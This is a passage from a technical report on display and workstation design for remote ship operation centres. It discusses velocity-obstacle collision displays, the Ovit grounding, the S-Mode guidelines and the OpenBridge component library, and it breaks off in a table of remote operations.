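The markings also have to change with own ship's role. If own ship is the stand-on vessel, its present course could lie in the solid region even though Rule 17 requires it to hold that course, at least at first. The calculation assumes that the other ship will do nothing, although the rules require it to give way. The display needs to show which ship has to act, or the red region will look like an instruction to turn.

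### Solution-space displays for ships

The same problem appears in a working prototype. *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that displays its solution space to a navigator aboard or in a shore centre. The horizontal axis shows changes of heading and the vertical axis changes of speed. Red areas lead to a collision or a pass inside the safety distance, blank areas are clear, and an asterisk marks the manoeuvre the software has chosen. If nobody intervenes, the ship carries out that manoeuvre. An operator who disagrees can pick another point in a blank area, and an alarm sounds if they pick one in a red area instead.

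They used velocity obstacles because, of the 14 representative collision-avoidance algorithms they compared, only this one could fully provide a person with all five kinds of output: one safe manoeuvre, the best manoeuvre, several alternatives, the whole safe region, and every dangerous region. An operator who dislikes a single recommended track has to analyse the encounter again from scratch, but one who can see the dangerous regions can check their own idea straight away.

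In the main simulation, own ship headed north at 10 knots and met a ship heading south-west at the same speed, with a safety distance of 0.2 nautical miles. The software selected a turn to port. Huang and colleagues had left the COLREGs out of the automatic mode and assigned them to the operator, arguing that experienced navigators interpret rules better than software does. In the manual runs, the operator entered a turn to starboard, and the software then kept to it because the port turn was no longer the smallest change.

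No human operators tested the display, so nobody knows how often an operator would catch the port turn. The design also needs somebody watching all the time, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge by comparing it to a car whose driver must constantly monitor the automation. That is a poor fit for a centre where an operator checks each ship for ten minutes in the hour, because the software would turn to port with nobody watching to object. It seems much safer to build the crossing rule into the planner and also draw it on the display, so that the operator can check whether the planner applied it correctly.

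The argument for showing the whole space is stronger in crowded water. To make the calculation manageable, the automatic mode replaces the irregular safe region with a simpler one that has a straight edge, which excludes some safe manoeuvres. Huang and colleagues point out that the software could fail to find a way out that a person looking at the full picture could see.

Their suggestion about timing is harder to accept. The system measures how much room for manoeuvre remains, and they propose that operators can delay the recommended action until the software finds no safe option left. Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to act early, and the widening band in the crossing encounter shows the disadvantage of waiting.

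Other maritime work has developed the method further. In *Generalized velocity obstacle algorithm for preventing ship collisions at sea*, Huang, Chen and van Gelder (2019) had already added ship dynamics to the calculation, so that it no longer assumed instant turns. In *Toward Functional Augmented Reality in Marine Navigation*, Procee, Borst and colleagues (2017) carried out a cognitive work analysis, a family of methods that includes work domain analysis. In *Using Augmented Reality to Improve Collision Avoidance and Resolution*, Procee, Borst and colleagues (2018) used that analysis to build an interface that shows navigators which combinations of course and speed stay out of another ship's protected zone. They predict better situation awareness and fewer near misses, but these are not measured results.

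### The evidence from aviation

The best source of measurements with people is research on cockpit displays, where the geometry is much the same. Van Dam found that conflicts between aircraft were confusing when drawn as tracks over the ground and much simpler when drawn as motion relative to the other aircraft. He then shifted the result back into the pilot's own courses and speeds. The derivation above follows the same order. The finished design showed the forbidden zones on the ordinary navigation display.

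He compared it with a conventional design that marks "no-go" bands on separate heading and speed scales. In the first experiment, performance and workload did not differ. In a later one he added explicit recommended manoeuvres to the conventional display and measured situation awareness directly. Pilots using the ecological display understood the conflict better and coped better with unforeseen situations, and most preferred it when the traffic was complex. They still didn't perform better. (A later section covers an experiment that compared heading bands with a recommended route.)

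One explanation is that there was little room for improvement, because pilots had only a few minor losses of separation with either display. Another is that awareness doesn't improve performance when an instruction already gives a good answer. The real test would be an event that nobody had planned for, but Van Dam had trouble staging one. He tried a hostile manoeuvre by another aircraft, but collecting enough data means repeating the event, and pilots soon stop being surprised. His experiments therefore give some support, but no firm proof, for the main promise of ecological design, that it helps when the unexpected happens.

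In *VOD-CA*, Nagler, Manske and colleagues tested a velocity-obstacle display from the German Aerospace Center on 24 people, mostly students with some flight-simulator experience. After a short presentation and three tutorials, the participants flew six scenarios. Nagler and colleagues report that all of them handled the display properly, even those who did not fully understand it. Scores on a comprehension questionnaire had no significant relationship with flying performance, but with 24 people only a fairly strong relationship would have shown up. The study did not compare the display with another one.

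### Learning, clutter and bad data

These results seem to conflict with Van Dam, who concludes that users need much more instruction and practice than his experiments allowed and calls ecological displays "expert interfaces for experts". Both can be true if they concern different levels of control. Keeping a marker out of a coloured triangle is close to skill-based control, and a student can learn it in an hour. Noticing that a triangle is misplaced or missing requires knowing what the triangles represent. A remote operator is there mostly to notice such errors, so plans for the display should include training time and a comprehension test.

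More training may not solve the problem of clutter. Each nearby ship adds another blocked region to the display, and a busy strait may leave little blank space. Van Dam found that adding other aircraft's planned turns introduced limits in several more dimensions and could easily make the display hard to use. He thinks complicated conflicts may need automation to compute the best way out, with the ecological display available to show the reasoning. That combination looks right for a remote centre regardless of clutter, because an operator responsible for six ships can't study six solution spaces but can open one when a planner proposes a turn.

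Drawing a limit can also tempt people to go right up to it, as some of Van Dam's pilots did with the forbidden zones. In the crossing encounter, a 35° turn lies just outside the band and gives a calculated passing distance of 1.02 miles, but the time the ship takes to turn would use up that margin. A soft edge, or a band that accounts for how the ship turns, would be less misleading than a sharp line.

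The picture is also only as accurate as the tracks it is drawn from. If the other ship were making 8 knots instead of the tracked 10, the starboard edge of the band would move from 034° to 040°, and the apparently safe 35° turn would give a passing distance of 0.80 miles. A boat that the sensors have missed produces no blocked region, so designers should be wary of how convincing a blank area looks. A later section deals with showing uncertain tracks.

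The biggest gap is in testing. The ship displays described here are supported by simulations or predictions, and the experiments with people took place in simulated cockpits. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, a review of the move from ship to shore, found that research and practical application are both limited and lag behind the technology. A buyer offered a solution-space display could reasonably ask the supplier to compare it directly with an ordinary list of CPA values, using qualified operators who start each trial busy with another ship. Some of the trials should include a planner that proposes the 16° turn to port.

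## S-Mode and standard navigation displays

Early on 18 September 2013, the chemical tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank, a shoal in the Dover Strait, while following a route on its ECDIS that led over the bank. The officer of the watch took 19 minutes to realise the ship was aground. Nobody was hurt, and the ship floated off on the rising tide. According to the *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), an inexperienced third officer had planned the route, the master had not checked it, and the warnings that should have exposed the mistake did not sound, or were ignored or misread.

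### Settings and warnings on Ovit

| Setting or warning | What it is for | On Ovit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety contour | A depth line between safe and possibly unsafe water, with an alarm if the ship is about to cross it | 30 metres, the factory default, which was far too deep for this ship |
| Cross-track distance | How far the ship may stray from its route before an alarm | Zero, which made the alarm worthless |
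| Highlighting of dangers ahead | Marks hazards in a zone in front of the bow | "Never", which almost certainly disabled the safety contour alarm as well |
| Audible alarm | Draws attention to any of these | Silent, because the sound output was not configured |
| Over-zoom bars | A pattern across the chart when its scale may hide important detail | Visible, but the officer did not recognise what it meant |
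| Route check | Lists hazards along the planned route | Listed the Varne Bank, but the officers took the words "no alarms" lower on the page to mean that the route was clear |

The company's own formula for the safety contour added an allowance for squat, the amount a moving ship sinks in shallow water, to the ship's draught, and multiplied the sum by 1.5:

(7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 metres

The ECDIS would then have used the next deeper line on the chart, at 20 metres. With the setting at 30 metres, Ovit crossed its safety contour so often that the contour became meaningless as a warning. The ship crossed it less than two hours before the grounding and again 17 minutes before. The 30-metre setting was the default that IMO's performance standard for ECDIS prescribes when the navigator doesn't choose a value. A standard default can therefore be wrong for a particular ship.

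MAIB also criticised the screens. The safety contour was one of several similar-looking settings on the same page, and "no alarms" referred to the data coming into the system, not to the route. In the foreword, the chief inspector wrote that over 30 manufacturers were making ECDIS, each with its own interface, and that there was little evidence of a common approach.

However, all of Ovit's deck officers had taken a course on this model and still could not use it properly, so differences between manufacturers do not explain this accident. Clearer wording and a more prominent safety contour might have helped them, but no standard layout would have made the master check the route.

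An operator ashore also had a chance to prevent the grounding. Dover Coastguard's radar display raises an alarm when a ship's projected track for the next six minutes enters a zone around the bank. It did so for Ovit 23 minutes before the ship grounded. The operator, an unsupervised trainee, was on the radio to another vessel and chose "authorise" instead of "acknowledge". Both options silence the alarm, but "acknowledge" keeps the ship's symbol flashing red and lets the alarm sound again when the ship enters the zone, while "authorise" turns the symbol black and prevents a second alarm.

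The coastguard had given operators no specific training in the alerting system. It later allowed only watch managers to authorise a ship's approach. This may be the most useful part of the report for the designer of a remote centre, because the trainee, much like a remote operator, was watching several ships from a screen and dealing with an alarm about one while busy with another.

### From one button to built-in features

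Standard symbols for navigation displays existed long before Ovit grounded. *Draft Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation Related Information* (2003), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), records that IMO's navigation sub-committee had asked the IEC, which writes technical standards for electrical equipment, to develop a common standard. This led to IMO's *Resolution MSC.191(79)* (2004), which set the performance standard for presenting navigation information on ships' displays, but manufacturers still designed their own menus and layouts.

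Many navigators wanted more uniform equipment. At conferences in 2002 and 2003 held by the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, delegates complained that bridge equipment was becoming too varied and that training taught officers to work each model's controls rather than to navigate safely with it. In 2007, the institute and the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations proposed S-Mode to IMO. Each manufacturer would keep its own interface, but a single action would switch any system to a standard one.

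Manufacturers feared that a uniform interface would discourage innovation. Around a hundred companies share a small market and compete on distinctive features, and standardisation would favour those that sold cheap, basic equipment over those that spent money on research. Their association, CIRM, argued that officers who could always call up a familiar screen would have little reason to learn the manufacturer's own interface. It also warned that an interface fixed by international agreement would be hard to update. In 2014 it asked IMO to drop the idea.

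Users were divided over S-Mode. The International Maritime Pilots' Association, whose members work on many different ships, supported CIRM and preferred a way to save and recall settings. Denmark replied that equipment had become so varied that something like S-Mode was necessary, and did not think it would stop manufacturers from innovating. Australia, Norway and several other states also wanted to keep S-Mode, and IMO kept it.

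*S-Mode update*, by CIRM's chief technical officer, Doherty, describes the compromise from the manufacturers' side. CIRM proposed "always-on" standardisation, in which certain elements would be the same on every manufacturer's normal display, with no separate mode. Other members of the working group accepted this, largely because it was the only proposal with a clear way to implement it. By November 2017, CIRM was co-sponsoring the first draft, IMO's *Guidelines on Standardized Modes of Operation, S-Mode* (2017). IMO approved the final version in June 2019 as MSC.1/Circ.1609, which people still call S-Mode even though the standard mode was dropped.

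The compromise seems better for emergencies, because with a separate mode, an officer confused by an unfamiliar screen has to remember that the standard one exists, switch to it and find their place again. But the compromise leaves much more to the manufacturer, so two S-Mode displays can still look quite different.

### What the guidelines contain and where they apply

Besides general human-factors principles, the guidelines standardise four features:

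- Terms, abbreviations and icons for common functions and information.
- The grouping of related information and controls, so that a navigator finds them together on any manufacturer's display.
- Default settings for radar and ECDIS, including where they are part of an integrated navigation system, which combines several instruments at one workstation.
- A list of functions that the user must be able to reach with a single or simple action, without searching through menus.

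The circular is voluntary, but IMO gave two of its appendices, on terms and icons and on grouping, more force by referring to them in *Resolution MSC.466(101)* (2019), which amended the 2004 performance standard. The resolution covers radar, ECDIS and integrated navigation systems installed on or after 1 January 2024, and all other navigational displays on a ship's bridge installed on or after 1 July 2025. Doherty describes the two appendices as mandatory for manufacturers from those dates, although the resolution "recommends" that governments ensure compliance. Older equipment can stay as it is, so a centre may supervise ships whose bridges follow different versions of the standard.

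The resolution doesn't refer to the appendix on quick access, but IEC 62288, the test standard for these displays, partly makes up for this. IEC (2021) explains that the standard supports the S-Mode guidelines as well as the IMO resolutions. Its current text, IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2024), has a requirement and test methods for single and simple operator actions on radar, chart and integrated displays, and a clause on default settings. A buyer who wants these features can cite the clauses instead of writing their own test.

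Manufacturers found the human-factors principles in the guidelines too general to design from. They need criteria that a laboratory can test against. The MASS Code's term "sufficient information" presents the same difficulty.

None of this automatically applies to a remote centre. The resolution covers displays "on the bridge of a ship", and the general requirements in the IEC standard have the same scope. A centre that installs an ordinary new ECDIS will get the S-Mode features, but a supplier building a custom chart display for the centre could leave them out unless the contract requires them.

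### What carries over to a shore workstation

Uniform displays matter more ashore than on a bridge. A ship's officer usually works with one set of equipment for months and can get used to its oddities. An operator responsible for six ships may switch ships every ten minutes. If each ship's data appeared in the layout of its equipment manufacturer, the operator would have to readjust every time.

**Terms and icons** carry over most easily. Operators will often come from ships and already know them. Using the same terms also avoids misunderstandings if operators have to discuss what is on the screen with a crew or pilot aboard. When a centre needs new terms, the coastguard's menu is an example of what to avoid. "Acknowledge" and "authorise" look alike and both silenced the alarm, but only one cancelled the later warning. A label such as "Allow to cross bank: no further alarms" would have been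 longer but much harder to choose by mistake.

Grouping is a useful starting point. IMO wants the most important information for each application to be permanently visible and made prominent by position, size and colour. In the crossing example, CPA and TCPA belong next to the other ship's course and speed, in the same place whichever ship the operator selects.

The evidence for S-Mode's particular groups is disputed. Doherty writes that CIRM's proposal went through thorough usability testing, which helped refine it. But *Logical grouping of data and control functions on the displays* finds that the S-Mode pattern covers only a limited amount of navigational data and that nobody had evaluated its usability. Both could be true if the tests focused on other features, such as icons. The working group also had a deadline and dropped anything that lacked immediate broad support, which limited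 the influence of its user studies. A centre should therefore test the grouping with its own operators, especially after adding camera pictures and link status, which a bridge display doesn't need to group in the same way.

Default settings need the most adaptation. On a bridge, restoring them gives a confused officer a known starting point, but ashore some of the values have to differ between ships. Ovit needed a safety contour of at least 13.35 metres. By the same formula, a ship with a draught of 4 metres and the same allowance for squat needs 7.5 metres. A single button that restored 30 metres for both would recreate Ovit's problem across the fleet.

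A safer design would separate display preferences from safety settings that depend on the ship and voyage. Colours, chart orientation and panel positions can be the same for every ship. The safety contour and the permitted distance from the route (the cross-track limit) should come from a record for each ship and voyage, and the screen should flag any value that is missing or still at the factory default. The station should also reject a cross-track limit of zero, which is never sensible.

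**Quick access** also applies in a remote centre, but the operator may first have to select a ship, so a single action becomes two and a quick press can affect the wrong vessel. On a bridge, a press can act only on the officer's own ship. For harmless functions, such as showing a target's details, speed matters most. For anything that changes a ship's course or cancels a warning, the control should show the ship's name. A confirmation step would reduce the risk further, but would be a poor choice for the emergency override, which should be immediate under the MASS Code.

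### What S-Mode does not address

Navigation displays are designed around one "own ship", with all other vessels shown as traffic. A centre has several own ships, and two of them may meet. Each would then appear as own ship on one display and as a target on the other. S-Mode has no convention for marking a target as one the centre also controls. Such a mark would be valuable because the centre's operator, or two operators working together, could coordinate the ships directly instead of guessing what the other bridge will do.

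The link to the ship adds a delay that is absent on the bridge. In the crossing example, the ships move relative to each other at 15.6 knots, or about 8 metres per second. If the data are 30 seconds old, the other ship is about 240 metres from its displayed position relative to own ship. The CPA is still correct if both ships have kept their course and speed, but the displayed TCPA is half a minute too long, and a turn that began within those 30 seconds isn't visible yet. The IEC standard has clauses on indicating the source and validity of data and whether the presentation has failed. A shore display could also indicate the age of each ship's data.

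S-Mode also has no standard way to show whether software, a crew or someone ashore is controlling the ship. The MASS Code requires a centre to show which location has control, but each supplier can display this differently. An operator who moves between centres could then find control shown in an unfamiliar way, the same kind of problem that led navigators to ask for S-Mode.

The biggest omission is the automated plan. Bridge displays show the route that a person has approved, and the IEC standard includes a "trial manoeuvre", which lets a navigator see the likely result of a change of course or speed before making it. This is the closest established feature to an intent display, but the planner's 40° turn should look different from it. Navigators have learned that a trial manoeuvre is hypothetical and that nothing happens until they act, whereas an autonomous ship may carry out its plan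 unless someone stops it. S-Mode also has no place for the planner's reasons.

IEC's November 2024 amendment corrected how displays interpret status codes from buoys, lights and other aids to navigation, but it did not fill these gaps. The standard is due to stay unchanged until a published stability date, when the committee will reconfirm, withdraw or revise it. Buyers should check for a newer edition before signing a contract. If the edition they use does not cover remote operation, they will have to specify the additional symbols themselves, ideally the same ones for every ship the centre handles.

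## OpenBridge and shared interface components

Ships' bridges and remote centres usually combine equipment from many suppliers. The radar may come from one company, the engine controls from another and the camera system from a third, each with its own menus, colours and way of handling alarms. Mallam and Nordby trace this mismatch partly to how owners buy ships, because suppliers deliver independent products whose differences become a problem once all the equipment is in one room. Nordby (2020) points out in *How OpenBridge seeks to improve maritime workplaces* that harbour pilots, who constantly move between ships, have to adjust on every shift.

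OpenBridge is a free, open-source set of designs and software components that different suppliers can use to build screens that look alike. Using it is voluntary. The Ocean Industries Concept Lab at the Oslo School of Architecture and Design launched it in March 2020 and leads the work under Professor Kjetil Nordby, with companies, universities and public bodies as partners. OpenBridge covers engine rooms and shore centres as well as navigation. It supplies the buttons and dials themselves, whereas S-Mode gives only guidelines.

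### What the library contains

The OpenBridge library has three parts. An application framework covers what almost every program needs, such as page navigation, alerts, dimming, settings and help. General components include buttons and menus. Specialised modules add maritime instruments, graphs, map elements, graphics for camera pictures and more than 1,500 icons.

The colours come in four palettes, for bright light, day, dusk and night. A developer chooses one with a single setting that applies to every component on the page. On a dark bridge, the night palette protects the officers' ability to see out of the window. Ashore, the palette should match the light in the room, because an operator in a sunlit office may be supervising a ship where it is night.

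The main rule for workplaces with several screens is that every screen uses the same framework, so that alerts and dimming work the same way in every supplier's program. The Maritime Executive's *OpenBridge 3.0 Launched* (2021) lists templates for ECDIS, radar and screen control. The OpenBridge library also covers physical controls such as thruster levers.

Version 6.0 added a section on manoeuvres and a way to show advice and limits inside a component, according to Marine Link's *OpenBridge 6.0 Design Framework Released* (2025). A supplier could use this to mark the blocked headings from the crossing encounter on the heading indicator, but the supplier's own software would still have to calculate them.

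### From drawings to code

For its first six years, OpenBridge was mainly a library of drawings in Figma, a web-based design tool. A designer could copy an alert list into a screen layout, but a programmer then had to write the software to make it work. OpenBridge found that companies were separately writing essentially identical components.

Companies shared the cost through a joint project, contributing between 20,000 and 250,000 Norwegian kroner (about €1,760 to €22,000) depending on how much they expected to use the code. They received it before the public did. Marine Link's *OpenBridge Open-Source Code Library Designed to Boost Shipping Safety* (2026) reports that the project publicly released 200 coded components in April 2026. A programmer can now insert a finished component with a short line of code and connect it to the ship's data.

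Sharing components as code also makes them easier to change. *Bridging the Gap Between Modern UX Design and Particle Accelerator Control Room* (2025) describes a shared library for an accelerator's control screens. When developers change an element in the library, every copy of it changes. This works best when one organisation runs all the screens, but on ships and in remote centres, each supplier decides when to install an update. OpenBridge's *Design resources* recommends version 6.1 but notes that several active projects still use 5.0, so one centre could have screens built with both versions.

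The code doesn't yet cover everything in the drawings. When the joint project began, the guideline contained more than 6,000 variants, and most components and their variations had no code. One component can have many variants, so the 200 released components may cover much more of the guideline than 200 out of 6,000. In 2025 the code package still carried a warning that it was in early development and might not be stable. OpenBridge's *Developer resources* describes the foundation as stable, with regular small updates to come. A supplier of safety-critical software should therefore choose one version, test it and record which one it is.

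Using the library doesn't prove that a product complies with the rules. OpenBridge's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the designs follow standards such as IEC 62288 but that suppliers must adapt each application to the regulations that apply to it. OpenBridge is still developing a service to check and approve products.

### An alert list on the bridge and ashore

The alert list shows how much of a component carries over from ship to shore. OpenBridge's *Alerts, BAM & CAM* turns the bridge alert management rules into a worked design. A designer adapts it to a particular product, a programmer inserts the coded version and connects it to the alert data, and the supplier tests the result against the technical standard.

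On a bridge, everything in the list concerns own ship. In the crossing encounter, the officer sees an alert about the ship to the north-east, acknowledges it and looks out of the window.

A remote centre can use the same list, with the same icons and colours, and a former ship's officer would recognise it immediately. But the list must also show the ship's name, the operator responsible and the age of the data for each alert, and it needs the sorting and handover functions from the MASS Code. If each supplier adds these features in its own way, the centre will have several different alert lists built from the same component.

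Some functions become riskier ashore. The OpenBridge design includes "shelving", which in alarm systems usually means setting an alert aside for a while. An operator might shelve an alert from one ship and then hand that ship to a colleague, who would not know about the alert. The Dover coastguard's "authorise" option caused a similar problem when it cancelled the later warning about Ovit. A centre could avoid this by returning all shelved alerts to the list at every handover.

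### OpenRemote

OpenRemote is a research project that extends OpenBridge to shore workplaces. Nordby (2024), in *Embracing open innovation in ROC workplace design*, says it aims to produce an open design guideline, consistent with the screens on ships, for centres that use equipment from several suppliers. He counts 22 partners, and slides published by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF name the Norwegian Maritime Authority, the classification societies DNV and Lloyd's Register, and equipment makers such as Kongsberg Maritime. The designers can hear objections early from the partners that assess ships, though those partners' involvement doesn't amount to approval.

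The project planned two main additions. The first is distributed situation awareness, where the knowledge needed for a task is spread across several people and systems. In the crossing encounter, the operator ashore might know the planned turn while a crew member aboard can see a fishing boat that the radar has missed. They don't need to share everything they know, but the operator needs to hear about the boat and the crew member needs to know that the ship is about to turn towards it. A shared display could let the crew member mark the boat on the operator's chart.

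The second addition covers interaction between people and automation, including showing what the software is doing and letting the operator step in. The researchers planned to set requirements for both additions, demonstrate them in a workplace with equipment from several suppliers, and then build them into the design system.

The published library offers less on autonomy than this plan suggests. In early 2026 OpenBridge listed six design cases, on instruments, industrial automation, augmented reality, small screens, alerts and application patterns. None was specifically about remote operation or about showing an autonomous ship's plan, although OpenBridge lists remote operation among its examples and Marine Link describes the library as equally suited to ships and remote centres. The master's thesis *OpenRemote Beta* (2022) proposes a display for monitoring several autonomous ships, meant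 to make clear when the operator should act, but it is a student's design concept that a supplier can't install.

A supplier who wants an intent display therefore has to build one from general parts, such as map lines, buttons and the manoeuvre components. Two suppliers could both use OpenBridge and still draw the 40° turn differently. One might use a dashed line for a turn awaiting approval, and the other for a turn already under way.

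A shared library could sensibly start with common symbols for proposed, active and completed manoeuvres, and a standard way to show how long the operator has left to stop a turn. Misreading either could be dangerous, and neither depends on how the planner works. The format for showing the planner's reasons should wait for tests with operators, because a shared library would spread an untested format to many products at once.

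### Registrations and working products

Fugro, a Dutch company that runs remote operation centres, was an early partner. Fugro (2022) described its work with the Oslo lab as "exploring" how to apply OpenBridge at sea and on land. Its director of innovation in Europe said the work had improved business efficiency, but the company gave no figures and did not say which of its centres, if any, were using the new screens. Two years later, Nordby reported "promising results" from early designs for underwater and surface vehicles, also without measurements.

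Interest in OpenBridge has grown quickly. More than 300 companies had registered by October 2020, according to *Ocean Industries Concept Lab*, and more than 1,000 by 2023, according to Soundings' *Developing User Interface Standards for Energy-Conscious and Safe Maritime Operations*. Users had downloaded the design files over 7,000 times before the code came out. These figures may overstate how many companies use OpenBridge, since a company can register out of curiosity and one designer can download the files several times.

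Soundings also mentions more than 50,000 ships, but that figure counts all ships to which the partners in a related project have delivered any kind of system, so it does not show how many have OpenBridge screens.

Soundings reports that new OpenBridge products regularly reach the market, some from companies outside the consortium. Marine Link names four companies that have shown how they use OpenBridge, Kongsberg, Maritime Robotics, Norwegian Electric System and SEAM, with applications that include unmanned vessels and remote centres for large ships. Software companies have made adoption easier. Beijer Electronics' *OpenBridge Design System*, for example, offers a free template for the company's screen-building tool. None of these sources gives the number of ships or centres that use OpenBridge screens every day, so a buyer should ask to visit an installation.

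### Evidence that consistency helps

Nordby, Mallam and Lützhöft (2019), in *Open user interface architecture for digital multivendor ship bridge systems*, say it is well documented that consistency helps to reduce human error, but experimental results are more mixed. Mendel (2012), in *Understanding the Relative Attentional Demands of the Dimensions of Interface Consistency*, reviewed six earlier studies, in which consistent interfaces improved performance, made no difference or made it worse.

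Mendel suspected that researchers had mixed up how a system looks with how it works. He had students run an imaginary spaceship for 30 minutes, then for another 30 minutes with a second version of the controls. Their priorities were to manage power and keep the ship on course, but they also had to complete orders from the captain. The second version looked different for some students, worked differently for others, and changed in both ways or neither for the rest. He analysed the results of 77 students, and the table shows each group's averages for each half-hour.

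| Second version of the controls | Orders completed | Course corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Same look, same operation | 111 → 137 | 563 → 642 |
| Same look, different operation | 125 → 136 | 503 → 463 |
| Different look, same operation | 116 → 114 | 533 → 563 |
| Different look, different operation | 115 → 105 | 555 → 548 |

Keeping the same look clearly helped students complete orders. But students whose controls looked the same and worked differently made fewer course corrections than before, while those whose controls had changed completely made about as many as before. More corrections generally went with better steering, although the relationship was modest. Mendel concludes that a familiar look with unfamiliar operation can be worse than changing everything. The course corrections support this, but students with familiar-looking controls that worked differently did as well on completed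 orders as those whose controls had not changed at all.

The benefit of consistent controls also faded on one important measure, the time students spent in a dangerous state. During the first six minutes with the second version, students whose controls had not changed averaged 27 seconds in that state, compared with 68 seconds for those whose controls had changed completely. In the last six minutes, the averages were 76 and 67 seconds. The early benefit could still matter in a centre where an operator spends ten minutes on each ship, because much of that time falls in those first minutes. However, remote operators would use the same systems every day and get used to their differences in a way that Mendel's students could not.

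*Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024) provides only limited evidence on whether displays should share a design. In the experiment, 25 licensed nuclear operators read plant values from their workstations, a large overview display, or both. The overview matched the workstations for twelve operators and used a different design and colour codes for the other thirteen. Accuracy was 90% with the matching design and 86% with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant.

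Operators took an average of about 9 seconds to answer with the matching design and 15 with the other. But the slower group included operators from a different type of reactor, who took about twice as long as their colleagues, and the overview display that group used was more detailed. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the display format might explain the difference, but they still call consistency crucial, which their data do not justify.

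A third experiment, *Comparison of Traditional and Integrated Bridge Design with SAGAT*, tested 26 experienced mariners in a simulator and found better situation awareness with an integrated navigation system when visibility was poor. However, integration brings information together, which is a different benefit from making separate systems look alike.

None of these experiments tested OpenBridge or measured how much training it saves. Some saving seems likely, since an operator who already knows the icons and menus has less to learn. A centre could measure the saving by training operators on one supplier's system and then timing how long they take to become competent on a second, with and without shared components.

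### Shared flaws and mismatched behaviour

Mendel's result points to a risk for OpenBridge. A library can make two suppliers' alert lists look identical, but what happens after the operator presses "acknowledge" depends partly on each supplier's software. One system might silence the alert at every station and the other only at the operator's own station. An operator who had learned the first system would have no visual warning that the second behaved differently.

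A company that supplies the whole workplace can decide both how its equipment looks and how it behaves. *Chasing the end user perspective in bridge design* describes how Rolls-Royce Marine, now part of Kongsberg Maritime, redesigned an entire bridge, from the consoles and levers to the software. Hansa compares OpenBridge to aviation, where pilots move between types of Airbus or Boeing, but that consistency also depends on one company designing the whole workplace. A remote centre that supervises ships from different yards can't rely on one supplier, so it needs a written description of what each shared control does and a test that repeats the same action on every supplier's system.

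Products that share components also share their faults. If the shared alert list did not mark old data after a satellite link failed, an operator who checked one supplier's screen against another's would see the same mistake on both. The developers could correct the code in a day, but each supplier would then have to install the new version and test its product again. Because the code is open, anyone can look for such faults, and the Oslo lab plans to check components against the guideline and collect reports of weaknesses.

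Even well-designed components can make a poor workplace. Baird Maritime describes a US accident report on a fast ferry that hit a dock in New York after its crew failed to switch over the controls properly. The investigators criticised a panel with many identical push-buttons and no indication of which mattered most. In a remote centre, the button that stops a planned turn could follow the guideline and still be hard to find if it were the same size and colour as the twenty buttons around it.

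## Arranging screens and controls in a remote operation centre

Before placing the buttons and alert lists that suppliers share, a centre's designer has to decide how many ships each desk serves. That number limits how much can stay on screen and where the controls can go, and it affects what has to change when one ship gets into difficulty.

### One desk per ship or one per group

The simplest layout gives each ship its own desk. New Atlas reports that, for a trial with the electric passenger ferry Estelle, the team duplicated the ferry's bridge system in a centre some 600 km away. An officer needs little retraining for such a desk and can't mistake one ship for another. Kongsberg's *Remote Operation Centre* (2022), a product presentation from the Norwegian supplier, cites regulation and familiarity as reasons for putting conventional ship systems on its workstations.

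Duplicating a ship's bridge ashore doesn't reduce the number of officers needed, and the MUNIN trials showed that bridge equipment can work poorly there. *Designing HMI for remote operation of urban autonomous ferries with CRIOP* describes a future in which each operator supervises several ferries from a centre, and describes a new interface as critical.

A group desk needs fewer operators but divides their attention among several ships. Kongsberg considers high-level commands suitable for a whole fleet, but expects an operator who overrides the software or steers directly to focus on one ship, so a group desk also needs a place for single-ship work. MUNIN's designers assumed that one person could monitor and control six ships. The project concluded only that its tests had not refuted this assumption, and its tests of remote manoeuvring were not fully successful.

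Rolls-Royce proposed separate desks for watching the fleet and helping individual ships. In its concept, as described by World Ports, staff at a fleet station watch all the ships at all times, while an operator at another station connects to one ship, helps it and disconnects. This keeps the fleet watch uninterrupted, but it takes more desks and people, and the operator who connects may know little about the encounter.

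A rough calculation shows how quickly a larger group causes clashes. Suppose each ship needs someone's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of n ships need it at the same moment is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

If each ship needs the operator's attention 5% of the time, independently of the others, an operator watching three ships will have two or more needing attention at once 0.7% of the time, or about 5 minutes in a 12-hour shift. With six ships, this rises to 3.3%, or about 24 minutes. The real figures would probably be higher, because fog or a failed satellite link can affect several ships at once. A desk that handles several ships therefore needs a second person within reach, with a screen that already shows the same ships.

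For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) visited ferries, remote centres and related workplaces, mainly in Nordic short-sea ferry operations. They gathered observations and interviews from 44 professionals, 27 of them navigators and 17 engineers or technical experts. In one centre, when an operator is busy with a critical event, a backup operator temporarily watches the rest of the fleet. Participants thought this arrangement could be fragile in a larger operation. Another organisation imagined two navigators and an engineer sharing four to six ships, which would divide the work by skill as well as by ship.

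### What five operations disclose

Companies publish much more about their ships than about the desks their remote operators use. The Massterly centre in Horten, Norway, is the most fully described. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes its expansion from one ship in July 2025 to two in October and a three-ship trial in February 2026. Kongsberg Maritime lists the machinery that the chief engineer can control from shore.

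Kongsberg Maritime describes the first campaigns of Reach Remote 1 and 2, the uncrewed survey vessels that it supplied and Reach Subsea operates. Haagensen (2026), president of data services at the survey company Ocean Infinity, gives an account of the company in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) covers a new centre for unmanned survey vessels. The Belgian company Seafar describes its service in *Operating vessels from shore control center*, and Kia gives the size of Seafar's fleet in *Remote monitoring and control of semi-autonomous vessels*.

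| Operation | Ships | People ashore | Screens | Controls ashore | Mode of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massterly, Horten | Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese (cargo) | One engineer for all three | Onboard alarms, camera pictures and ship drawings, with added graphics | Power, ballast water and deck machinery | Engineering ashore, navigation aboard |
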